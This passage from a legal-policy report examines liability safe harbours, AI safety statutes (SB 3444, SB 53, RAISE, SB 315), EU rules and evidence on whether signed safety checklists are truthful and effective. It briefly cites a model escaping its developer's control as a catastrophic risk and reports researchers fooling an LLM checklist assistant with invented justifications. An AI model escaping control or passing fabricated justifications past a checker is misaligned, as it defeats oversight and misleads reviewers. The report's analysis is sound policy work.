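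OpenAI changed its position within weeks. Transformer quotes written testimony in which Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it might help states align with emerging national standards, and had been silent on the safe harbor. That account is generous to OpenAI, because the safe harbor was the bill's main effect and the bill's sponsor had called it an initiative of OpenAI.

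The bill stalled in the Senate. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026, and the Senate twice extended its committee deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, a different AI safety bill that has no liability shield.

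### Protection for professional tools and certified developers

Two other American proposals would give developers narrower protection. One is the RISE Act (Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system while serving a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and keep updating a model card, which describes how the system was tested and where it fails, and a specification of how the system should behave. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill.

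The RISE Act assumes that a trained professional can judge the system's output if the developer is honest about its limits. A patient could still sue a doctor who followed bad advice from the system without checking it. But if the doctor had read the documents and behaved reasonably, and the developer had been careless but not reckless, the patient might recover nothing from either. A system can also have a complete model card and still not be reasonably safe.

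Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. A developer's own signature would not be enough for this protection, because an outside organisation would have to check its work.

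Connecticut has taken a small step towards private certification. According to Transformer, its legislature passed a bill in 2026 to create a voluntary pilot programme in which "Independent Verification Organizations" assess AI systems.

### Whether safe harbours are worth their cost

Defenders of safe harbours argue that companies take more care when they know in advance what the law requires. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer learns whether it did enough only when a jury decides, perhaps years after release. If the legislature lists the steps that will protect a developer, the developer can budget for them and record them without worrying that a lawyer will find fault with the records. Ohio's legislature presented its law as an incentive for voluntary improvement, and some states have tried similar protection for doctors who follow clinical guidelines.

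This argument is most convincing where a good standard exists. Ohio could refer to cybersecurity frameworks that companies had used for years. There is no consensus on how to measure AI risk, so an AI safe harbour would have to rely on a less mature standard. SB 3444 avoided the problem by letting each developer write its own standard, which Michigan's highest court had refused to let a nursing home do in *Meyers v. Rieck*.

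A fixed standard also goes out of date. A list of tests written for a chatbot may be of little use for an agent that can spend money and write its own software. Ball's private certifiers could revise their standards faster than a legislature could amend a statute. But developers would choose and pay their certifiers, which would give certifiers a reason to be lenient. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence, which would end its clients' protection. That might work if officials noticed the leniency early, but they might notice only after a catastrophe.

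Another objection is that a shield removes the incentive to do more than the conditions require. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example would have no legal reason to spend another $40 million to halve the remaining risk. Reputation and contracts would still give it some reason, but those incentives exist without the shield too, and they may be too weak for a company facing heavy competition.

A liability shield also leaves someone else to bear the loss. Ball's version is easier to defend on this point than SB 3444, because it covers only misuse by customers, and the person who misuses the model remains liable. But a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is unlikely to have enough money to compensate the patients. Connecticut's approach to data breaches avoids much of this problem because it removes only punitive damages.

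A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would have little legal effect in a negligence claim, because the claimant already has to prove that the developer was careless, although it may impress the jury. Legislatures that want to change the outcome of many cases therefore need a complete defence, and have to be much more careful about its conditions. Ohio's conditions are better than those in SB 3444 because they test the company's programme against an outside standard and require the company to keep following the programme.

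### Laws that require documents without a shield

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety documents, and none protects them from negligence claims in return. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, which the other two states largely copied. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million.

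A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its precautions before deciding to deploy a model. When the developer deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

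The table below draws partly on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
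| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California once considered a requirement much closer to a signed safety checklist. The April 2024 version of an earlier bill, SB 1047 (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), would have required many developers of large models to certify each year that they had complied with it. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certification could have been a crime. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that year. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* describes liability for catastrophic harm as SB 1047's most controversial provision.

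SB 53 has no annual certificate, but it forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Illinois uses nearly the same words, and New York also penalises statements that break its own version of the rule.

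The California and Illinois rules also cover unpublished statements. If a manager signed a checklist stating that the developer had completed every test in its framework, and gave it to an auditor or a state official, a false entry could violate the rules. The good-faith exception would protect a manager who reasonably relied on her engineers, but it would be much less likely to protect one who signed without asking them.

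Illinois brought back a signature requirement, but it applies to an outside auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the results. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

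The auditor's signature is stronger evidence than an engineer's signature on her own work, but it covers only whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether a better framework would have prevented more harm. Latham & Watkins also expects few firms to have both auditing experience and enough knowledge of AI safety.

An audit report that records a deviation could still help a claimant prove breach, while one that records none could help the developer. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The public records exemption covers unredacted copies held by state officials, but does not mention pre-trial disclosure between the parties to a lawsuit.

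*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. This is a sensible way to find faults early, but any fault left unfixed could count against the developer unless its lawyers could keep the report confidential.

### Citing a breach of these laws in a negligence claim

The New York and Illinois acts both state that they do not create a private right of action, meaning a right for injured people to sue over a violation of the act itself (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*; SB 315, section 25). California's law provides for a civil penalty enforced by the Attorney General (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An injured person therefore cannot sue simply because a developer failed to publish its framework.

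An injured person can still sue in negligence, because that claim does not depend on the statute. The Illinois law is particularly clear about this, since section 30 provides that its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer that fully complied with the act could therefore still lose a negligence case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "safe-harbor provision" in the act, but the provision only lets a developer satisfy the state's requirements by complying with an equivalent federal standard, and is not a defence to an injured person's claim.

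The weight a court would give to a breach is harder to predict. California's presumption of negligence applies only if the violation caused the injury, the injury was the kind the law was meant to prevent, and the claimant belonged to the group it was meant to protect. New York courts generally treat a breach of a specific duty in a state statute as negligence in itself. In Illinois, a breach of a safety statute is prima facie evidence of negligence, which is enough to prove carelessness unless the defendant shows that it acted reasonably.

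A developer would argue that a court should not give such weight to laws that leave enforcement to the Attorney General. In New York, it could cite the legislature's fairly broad bar on any private action "associated with violations" of the act. The claimant could reply that she was suing over the developer's carelessness and using the violation only to prove it. Her argument seems better, at least for admitting the violation as some evidence of carelessness. A judge might still hesitate to treat it as conclusive.

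Much would depend on which duty the developer broke. Suppose the developer promised in its framework not to release a model capable of helping amateurs make a biological weapon unless a certain filter was working. A manager ticks the box confirming that the filter is working when it is off, and someone uses the model to poison hundreds of people. The developer has broken a statutory duty to comply with its own framework, and the harm is what the law was meant to prevent. If the developer had instead published its transparency report a week late, the claimant would struggle to show that the delay caused the harm.

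These laws would be much less useful to the family of one person who died after talking to a chatbot. They concern risks to more than 50 people in a single incident, so the death would probably not be the kind of harm the laws were meant to prevent. The family could still try to use the developer's framework as they would any other internal rule.

In claims over catastrophic harm, the laws could change the argument over whether a company's internal rules are admissible. New York judges exclude an internal rule that demands more than reasonable care, but from 2027 the RAISE Act will let the Attorney General penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A claimant could argue that the framework is no longer just a voluntary standard. Developers may respond by promising less, although they must still cover all the required subjects and publicly explain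 any material change.

Claimants could also cite the California legislature's findings in SB 53, which describe publishing safety frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted. This is better evidence of custom than Kierans and colleagues had for their argument that every developer must have a plan for halting. However, it shows only that developers usually publish a framework, not that they usually run any particular test. The legislature also wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes almost the same sentence, but neither legislature explained what due care would require.

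New York's Section 1427 also gives developers some support by preserving their right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). A developer would probably use this to blame a customer who misused its model. That argument would be weaker if the developer's own framework had listed the misuse as a risk and promised a precaution that the developer never took.

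### European rules on missing evidence

The European Union goes further in counting a company's failure to produce documents against it. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove only a defect, damage, and a causal link between them.

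Under Article 9 of the directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets. According to the recitals, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A developer could therefore have to turn scattered test logs into a document the claimant's expert can use.

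Under Article 10, if the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage she suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

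Suppose a patient in Germany takes too much medicine because an AI system calculated the wrong dose. She shows the court the system's advice and her medical records, and the court orders the developer to produce its safety checklist and test results. If the developer has these documents but refuses to produce them, the court presumes that the system was defective. If the developer produces a checklist with every box ticked, the patient can still win by proving that the system was not as safe as people were entitled to expect, however careful the developer was.

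If the developer never made a checklist, the presumption for failing to disclose evidence may not apply, because the developer cannot disclose a document that does not exist. The patient might argue that another EU law required the document, but she would have to persuade the court that the requirement was a safety rule meant to prevent her injury. She may do better under another part of Article 10, which requires the court to presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely.

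This partly resembles the English decision in *Keefe*, but that case concerned noise readings the company had a duty to take, while Article 9 mainly concerns evidence a company already has. The directive does not bind English courts, so *Keefe* will remain more useful there.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have applied to negligence and other fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. In some cases, the court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one.

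That second presumption would have helped with the problem that defeated many claimants in the cases about missing risk assessments, though the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her injury. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs negligence claims in the EU, and a missing checklist may count for more in one member state than in another.

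### Federal proposals and strict liability

In the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several plans that would affect AI developers' liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care would not by itself fix the weight of a checklist, which would presumably remain some evidence of whether the company had met the duty. The override could matter more, because if it reached state negligence law as well as statutes such as SB 53, injured people might lose the claims that the Illinois legislature took care to preserve.

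Other proposals aim to expand developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

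The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill, would create federal product liability claims against AI developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty (a specific promise about a product). A developer that advertises its checklist could face a warranty claim if it falsely told customers that it had tested every version for a particular fault, whether or not that testing was a reasonable precaution.

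Strict liability would further reduce the value of careful paperwork. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* as a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare developing and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, for which the law imposes liability however careful the defendant was. A frontier developer would be liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", so even a truthful, complete and sensible checklist would be no defence.

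The model bill covers harm on nearly the same scale as SB 3444, including 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, but reaches the opposite result. It would also add up deaths from all of a developer's models over any 12 months, so 100 separate suicides caused by a company's chatbots in a year could qualify. The shield in SB 3444, by contrast, was written with weapons and autonomous crimes in mind.

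Developers would still have some use for their records. Claimants would have to prove that a frontier model caused the harm, and developers might be able to use logs to show that the model did not. If several developers had contributed to the model, each would be liable to the victims for the full amount, but could recover part of it from the others based on each developer's contribution to the harm. Records of who trained and modified the model would help to determine these shares, though records of how carefully they had tested it might not.

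The model bill also preserves negligence claims. Someone whose injury fell below its thresholds would have to rely on negligence or another existing claim, and evidence of the developer's testing would matter as much as it does now. Even after a catastrophe, victims might also sue in negligence, because proof that the developer knowingly skipped a test could support punitive damages. The checklist would then help the developer mainly to limit damages, since it could no longer defeat the claim.

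## Studies of whether signed checklists are true and whether they prevent harm

A court that gives weight to a completed checklist assumes that staff usually do the steps they tick. A legislature that rewards a company for having a checklist also assumes that the steps prevent harm. Researchers have tested both assumptions mainly in operating theatres, where most hospitals now use a version of the World Health Organization's 2008 Surgical Safety Checklist. The team goes through it before the anaesthetic ("sign in"), before the first cut ("time out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign out"). The WHO designed the checklist to be spoken aloud, but hospitals often also keep a ticked or signed record, which is what a court would see.

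### Eight hospitals and the province of Ontario

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known evidence for surgical checklists. The researchers followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, then introduced a 19-item checklist and followed another 3,955. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the major complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

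The study had no comparison group of hospitals working without the checklist, so something else might have caused part of the improvement. The researchers kept the study under a year to reduce this risk, and the result held whichever hospital they left out of the analysis. They could not exclude the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work more carefully when they know they are being studied, but complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room.

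It is also unclear which part of the programme helped. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At the hospital with the most complications, the share of patients given timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as would be expected with timelier antibiotics. Another hospital was already taking all six measures for 94% of its patients. That figure hardly changed, but its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team introductions and briefings may have made the difference there, or the checklist may have had little to do with it.

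Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied a much larger group of hospitals and found almost no effect. They compared 109,341 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 operations in the three months after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Complications after children's operations in Ontario did not fall either, with a rate of 4.08% before hospitals introduced the checklist and 4.12% after.

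*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) summarises several doctors' objections to the Ontario result. The study relied on the hospitals' own reports that they used the checklist in 98% of operations. Most of the hospitals had not adapted the checklist to their needs, and staff received educational material but no formal training. Three months was also a short time to change habits. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued that a checklist depends on how people in the operating theatre behave, which a ministry order alone does not change.

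If Leape is right, the study by Haynes and colleagues measured the effect of a checklist introduced with a local leader at every hospital, support from managers and a training programme, while the Ontario study measured the effect of a government mandate. The Ontario study is probably the better guide for a legislature, because a legislature can require a document much more easily than it can make people enthusiastic about using it.

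Checklists may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. The figures are compatible with a fall in the odds of death of up to a fifth, or with a very slight rise, but not with the near-halving in the earlier study. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die even without checklists. At the four hospitals in high-income countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance.

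### Randomised trials

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a more rigorous test at two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, in random order, so that the researchers could compare each specialty's results before and after. Patients had complications in 19.9% of the 2,212 operations without the checklist and in 11.5% of the 2,263 operations in which staff used all three parts. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

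The 11.5% figure excludes 820 operations, more than a quarter of those performed after the checklist was introduced, because staff used only part of it or none. This could make the checklist look more effective than it was if teams tended to skip it in difficult operations. But with those operations included, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 without them. The review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* raises the more serious problem that the two groups had different mixes of surgery. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the first group and 55% of the second. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency and several other factors, and the effect remained.

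The same review describes a trial in India that randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Patients in the checklist group had fewer deaths, less bleeding and fewer wound complications, but the total complication rate did not differ. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in, and may have carried habits from one group to the other.

The trials suggest that a surgical checklist helps when teams really use it, but a patient who sued because her surgeons had skipped it could not prove causation from these averages alone. The Norwegian figures imply that the checklist would have prevented about 42% of the complications that patients had without it (8.4 out of 19.9). In the eight-hospital study, the figure is 36% for complications and 47% for deaths. The balance of probabilities requires more than 50%, so the patient would need evidence about her own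 operation, such as an infection after nobody gave her antibiotics. A claimant suing an AI developer would have a weaker case, because there are no comparable trials of release checklists.

### Records compared with what observers saw

Some researchers have compared completed checklists with what happened during the operations. Giles, Munn and colleagues sent trained observers to 11 hospitals for *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017). Brown, Bermingham and colleagues did the same at their own hospital for *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (2021). Møller and colleagues watched video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen.

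| Study | Setting | Completion in the records | Completion seen by observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giles and colleagues | 11 Australian hospitals | 86% | 27% |
| Brown and colleagues | One hospital, before improvements | 100% | 3.5% |
| Møller and colleagues | One operating theatre in Copenhagen | 89% | 47% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since hospitals used different checklists and researchers defined completion differently. But the records overstated completion in every study.

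The Copenhagen study gives the most detail about why the records differed from what researchers found. Møller and colleagues credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, which explains part of the difference. Staff checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but they announced the check in only one of the 45 operations, while the records showed it in 36. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to qualify. A patient suing over a faulty oximeter would care whether it worked, not whether anyone had announced the check. In a claim over a sponge left inside the patient, the timing of the count could matter a great deal.

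Other entries are harder to excuse. Nine operations had no sign out, but only three of the records lacked one, so at least six recorded a conversation that never took place. In 31 records, the nurse ticked all eight items for the time out, but on video no team completed more than six. No team confirmed during the time out that the patient was in the correct position or that the surgical area was sterile. Only the operating room nurses could tick the boxes, although many of the items concerned the work of surgeons and anaesthetists.

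The records sometimes left out steps that had been done. Every team confirmed the patient's identity at sign in, but six records had no tick for it. A claimant would have been wrong to use any of those blanks as proof that the team had skipped the check.

A tick is evidence that staff did a step only to the extent that they tick the box more often when they have done it than when they have not. If they tick it almost every time regardless, the tick proves very little, even if the step usually happens. For example, nurses ticked the Copenhagen item on equipment problems in 40 of the 42 sign outs they recorded, but teams mentioned it in only three of the 36 that took place. This supports the English judges who gave little weight to repetitive entries, but a court would need evidence like the GPS data in Karpasitis's case to find that a particular nurse made a false entry on a particular day.

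Copenhagen and the Australian hospitals may not be typical. In a study published by AHRQ (2024), the US agency for research on healthcare quality, teams performed at least 80% of the checklist items in about half of all operations. The systematic review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that teams started the checklist more than 90% of the time, but observed completion varied widely and was worst at sign out. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) attributed poor adherence at a children's hospital to how the hospital had introduced the checklist.

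Staff talk openly about box-ticking, which means completing a checklist without doing or thinking about the work it records. Gillespie, Withers and colleagues, in *Factors that drive team participation in surgical safety checks* (2016), interviewed 70 people, nearly all of them staff at a large Australian hospital, and some of the staff called it "tick-n-flick". A surgeon said that if staff tick every box without talking to the patient, the checklist "doesn't prevent anything". But an anaesthetist said that even ticking and flicking was occasionally a reminder of something. A nurse described a late-night emergency operation where the nurses noticed that the consent form was wrong after the anaesthetist had already sedated the patient. So a checklist can prevent some harm even where its records are unreliable.

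### A safety case that missed the fire hazard

A safety document can also mislead even if every tick in it is true, if the people who wrote it never looked properly for the danger. On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out on an RAF Nimrod, XV230, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

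The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave thought it "missed the key dangers", and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

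The approvals did not help much either. *The Nimrod Review* found that BAE Systems had left many of the hazards open or unclassified but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ then supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. A court given only the finished file would have seen a large company's analysis, a government department's acceptance and an independent adviser's support.

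One disaster isn't enough to estimate how often safety cases fail, because few people investigate the safety cases of aircraft that haven't crashed. But an AI developer whose last model caused no trouble could easily assume the next one is safe, just as people assumed the Nimrod was safe because nothing had gone wrong yet. The exception in SB 3444 for models similar to earlier ones might have encouraged that assumption.

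### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

Judges might give a safety document too much weight just because respectable companies usually have one. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, developed a theory of how this happens, most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). American civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by introducing measures such as written policies, grievance procedures and diversity training, which looked much the same whether or not they changed how managers treated people. In time, judges began to accept these measures as compliance. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations the law was supposed to regulate had helped decide what it meant.

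Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished three ways a judge might use an employer's anti-discrimination policy: merely mentioning it, treating it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, or deferring to it, which meant inferring fair treatment from the policy's existence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period, and was more likely when the claimants had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that the judge could not observe directly. Claims against AI developers may often depend on such facts, because a judge cannot easily see how carefully a company tested its model.

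The US Supreme Court made part of this approach law in 1998, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer can defend some harassment claims by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. In practice, a written policy and a complaints procedure do much to establish this defence. But the city lost in *Faragher*, partly because it had never given its policy to the lifeguards who worked at the beach.

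The theory is limited because court opinions record how judges reasoned but do not independently establish whether the employer discriminated. Some of the deference may be justified if employers with good procedures treat people better, and there is evidence that some structures do work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to increase the number of women and black people in management, while making particular people responsible for progress did considerably more. A judge would therefore be wrong to give all these programmes the same weight or to dismiss them all as being for show.

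It is also unclear whether judges in negligence cases behave the same way. Discrimination claims often depend on an employer's motive, which is hard to prove, while an injured person can often point to a physical hazard. In the claims against Dunnes Stores and Hertfordshire County Council, judges looked beyond the defendant's records and found against the defendant. These cases are not a random sample, so they show that judges can look beyond an impressive record but not how often they do. Edelman's sample also ended in 1999, and nobody appears to have repeated her study on negligence claims over safety checklists.

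### Checklists in AI work

Researchers studying AI checklists have mostly examined what practitioners want from them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for finding and reducing unfairness in AI systems (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). The practitioners thought it could turn informal habits into a regular process and give employees who already worried about fairness something to point to when they raised a problem. The researchers warned that teams might misuse a checklist that did not fit their work, and that a company's culture would affect how effective the checklist was. They did not test whether teams would complete the checklist truthfully or whether it would make any system fairer.

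Academic conferences provide the largest collections of completed AI checklists. Authors who submit to EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their research and cite the relevant part of the paper. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined the checklists for all 3,124 papers in its EMNLP 2025 collection. In the 1,809 main-track papers, authors followed the checklist much more closely on whether others could reproduce their work than on ethics and effects on society, and most dismissed the risks of what they had built.

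This failing differs from the one in the operating theatres. The authors knew that the conference would publish their answers, and many openly answered "no" or "not applicable" where a nurse in Copenhagen might have ticked the box. An honest "no" is better evidence than a falsely ticked box, though it may not help a developer in court. The weak answers on risk are still a bad sign, because a claimant would care most about that part of a release checklist.

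At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, authors also answered "yes" to most questions. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an experiment in which authors volunteered 234 papers to be checked by an assistant built on a language model. The assistant compared each paper with its checklist answers and pointed out answers that needed improvement. Most authors who replied to a survey found it useful. But when the researchers tried to game the assistant, they could raise the scores it gave by inventing justifications. The assistant checked answers only against the paper's text, so it could not verify that anyone had done the experiments described there.

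Neither conference study covers a company deciding whether to release a product. Outside reviewers have begun to examine some developers' safety reports, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of a developer's internal checklist with its computer logs. Such a comparison should be easier than filming surgery, because the logs usually exist already. Until someone publishes one, courts have no good estimate of how often AI engineers tick boxes for tests they did not run.

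### Design features that may encourage honest completion

Spot checks have some of the most direct support. Brown and colleagues carried out five audits in which observers watched staff at work, and compliance at their hospital rose from 3.5% to 63%. The hospital also coached staff, ran an education campaign and changed the form, so the audits' contribution is unknown. An audit of the patients' notes had put compliance at 100%, so checking the paperwork would not have been enough.

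The hospital also replaced the paper checklist with a reusable laminated one, which staff found easy to fit into their work. The hospital became better at doing the checks, but it may have had less written evidence to show a court, because a form that staff reuse for the next patient is a poor record of the last operation.

Naming the person responsible for each item also looks promising. Jain and colleagues observed 45 operations before assigning responsibility for items and giving staff a memory aid, and 59 afterwards. The share of items completed rose from 27% to 77%, but staff also received training and there was no comparison group. Naming the person responsible would avoid the problem in Copenhagen, where nurses recorded what surgeons and anaesthetists had supposedly done. An AI developer could have the engineer who ran each test sign for it, instead of asking one manager to sign for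 everything.

Redesigning the form can also help. Cushley, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Writing's on the wall*, tried a new version of the surgical checklist, adjusted it after feedback from staff and introduced it in stages. Compliance reached 99% for sign in and 100% for time out. However, hospitals are more likely to publish successful projects, and it is hard to know whether such high compliance lasts after the project team leaves.

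Requiring a second signer may do little to make a checklist more reliable. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medicine. The hospital required a second nurse to check many of the doses, but that nurse nearly always knew the first nurse's answer and rarely worked it out independently. Mandatory double-checking was not associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose, perhaps because they had a reason to pay attention. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case also suggests that a second signature can add little. A second signature on an AI checklist would mean more if the signer had to rerun a sample of the tests before seeing the first engineer's results.

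Signing a form at the top, before filling it in, probably does not make people more honest than signing at the end. Shu and colleagues reported in 2012 that it did, and some organisations adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers and others published larger experiments that found no such effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments.

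There is a strong logical case for attaching evidence to a checklist, such as a log file or a test report, but little direct research on it. The video from Copenhagen and the GPS data from Hertfordshire both exposed entries that looked fine on paper, and staff who know such data exists may be less tempted to tick a box for work they have not done. The evidence has to come from something other than the signer's own account, because invented explanations could pass an automated check in the NeurIPS experiment. A developer could design its checklist so that an engineer cannot tick "self-harm test complete" until the software finds a log of that test on the exact version due for release. This would prevent most false entries about whether a test ran, but someone would still have to read the results and decide whether it was the right test.

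## Studies of how jurors and litigants treat compliance

Even an accurate checklist does little to help a defendant if jurors give it no weight or the claimant's lawyer can use it against the company. Doctors have had this problem for decades, because a patient's lawyer can compare the medical notes with published clinical guidelines. Most of the evidence on how compliance affects a defendant's case therefore comes from medicine.

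### Clinical guidelines in malpractice claims

Hyams et al. (1995), in *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation*, reviewed 259 claims opened at two American insurers between 1990 and 1992. Guidelines played a part in only 17 of them, counting against the doctor in 12 and in the doctor's favour in four. Those numbers are too small for a reliable ratio, but the researchers also surveyed 960 malpractice lawyers and found a similar pattern. The 578 who replied reported that, once a suit had begun, lawyers used guidelines against the doctor in 54% of cases and for the doctor in 22.7%.

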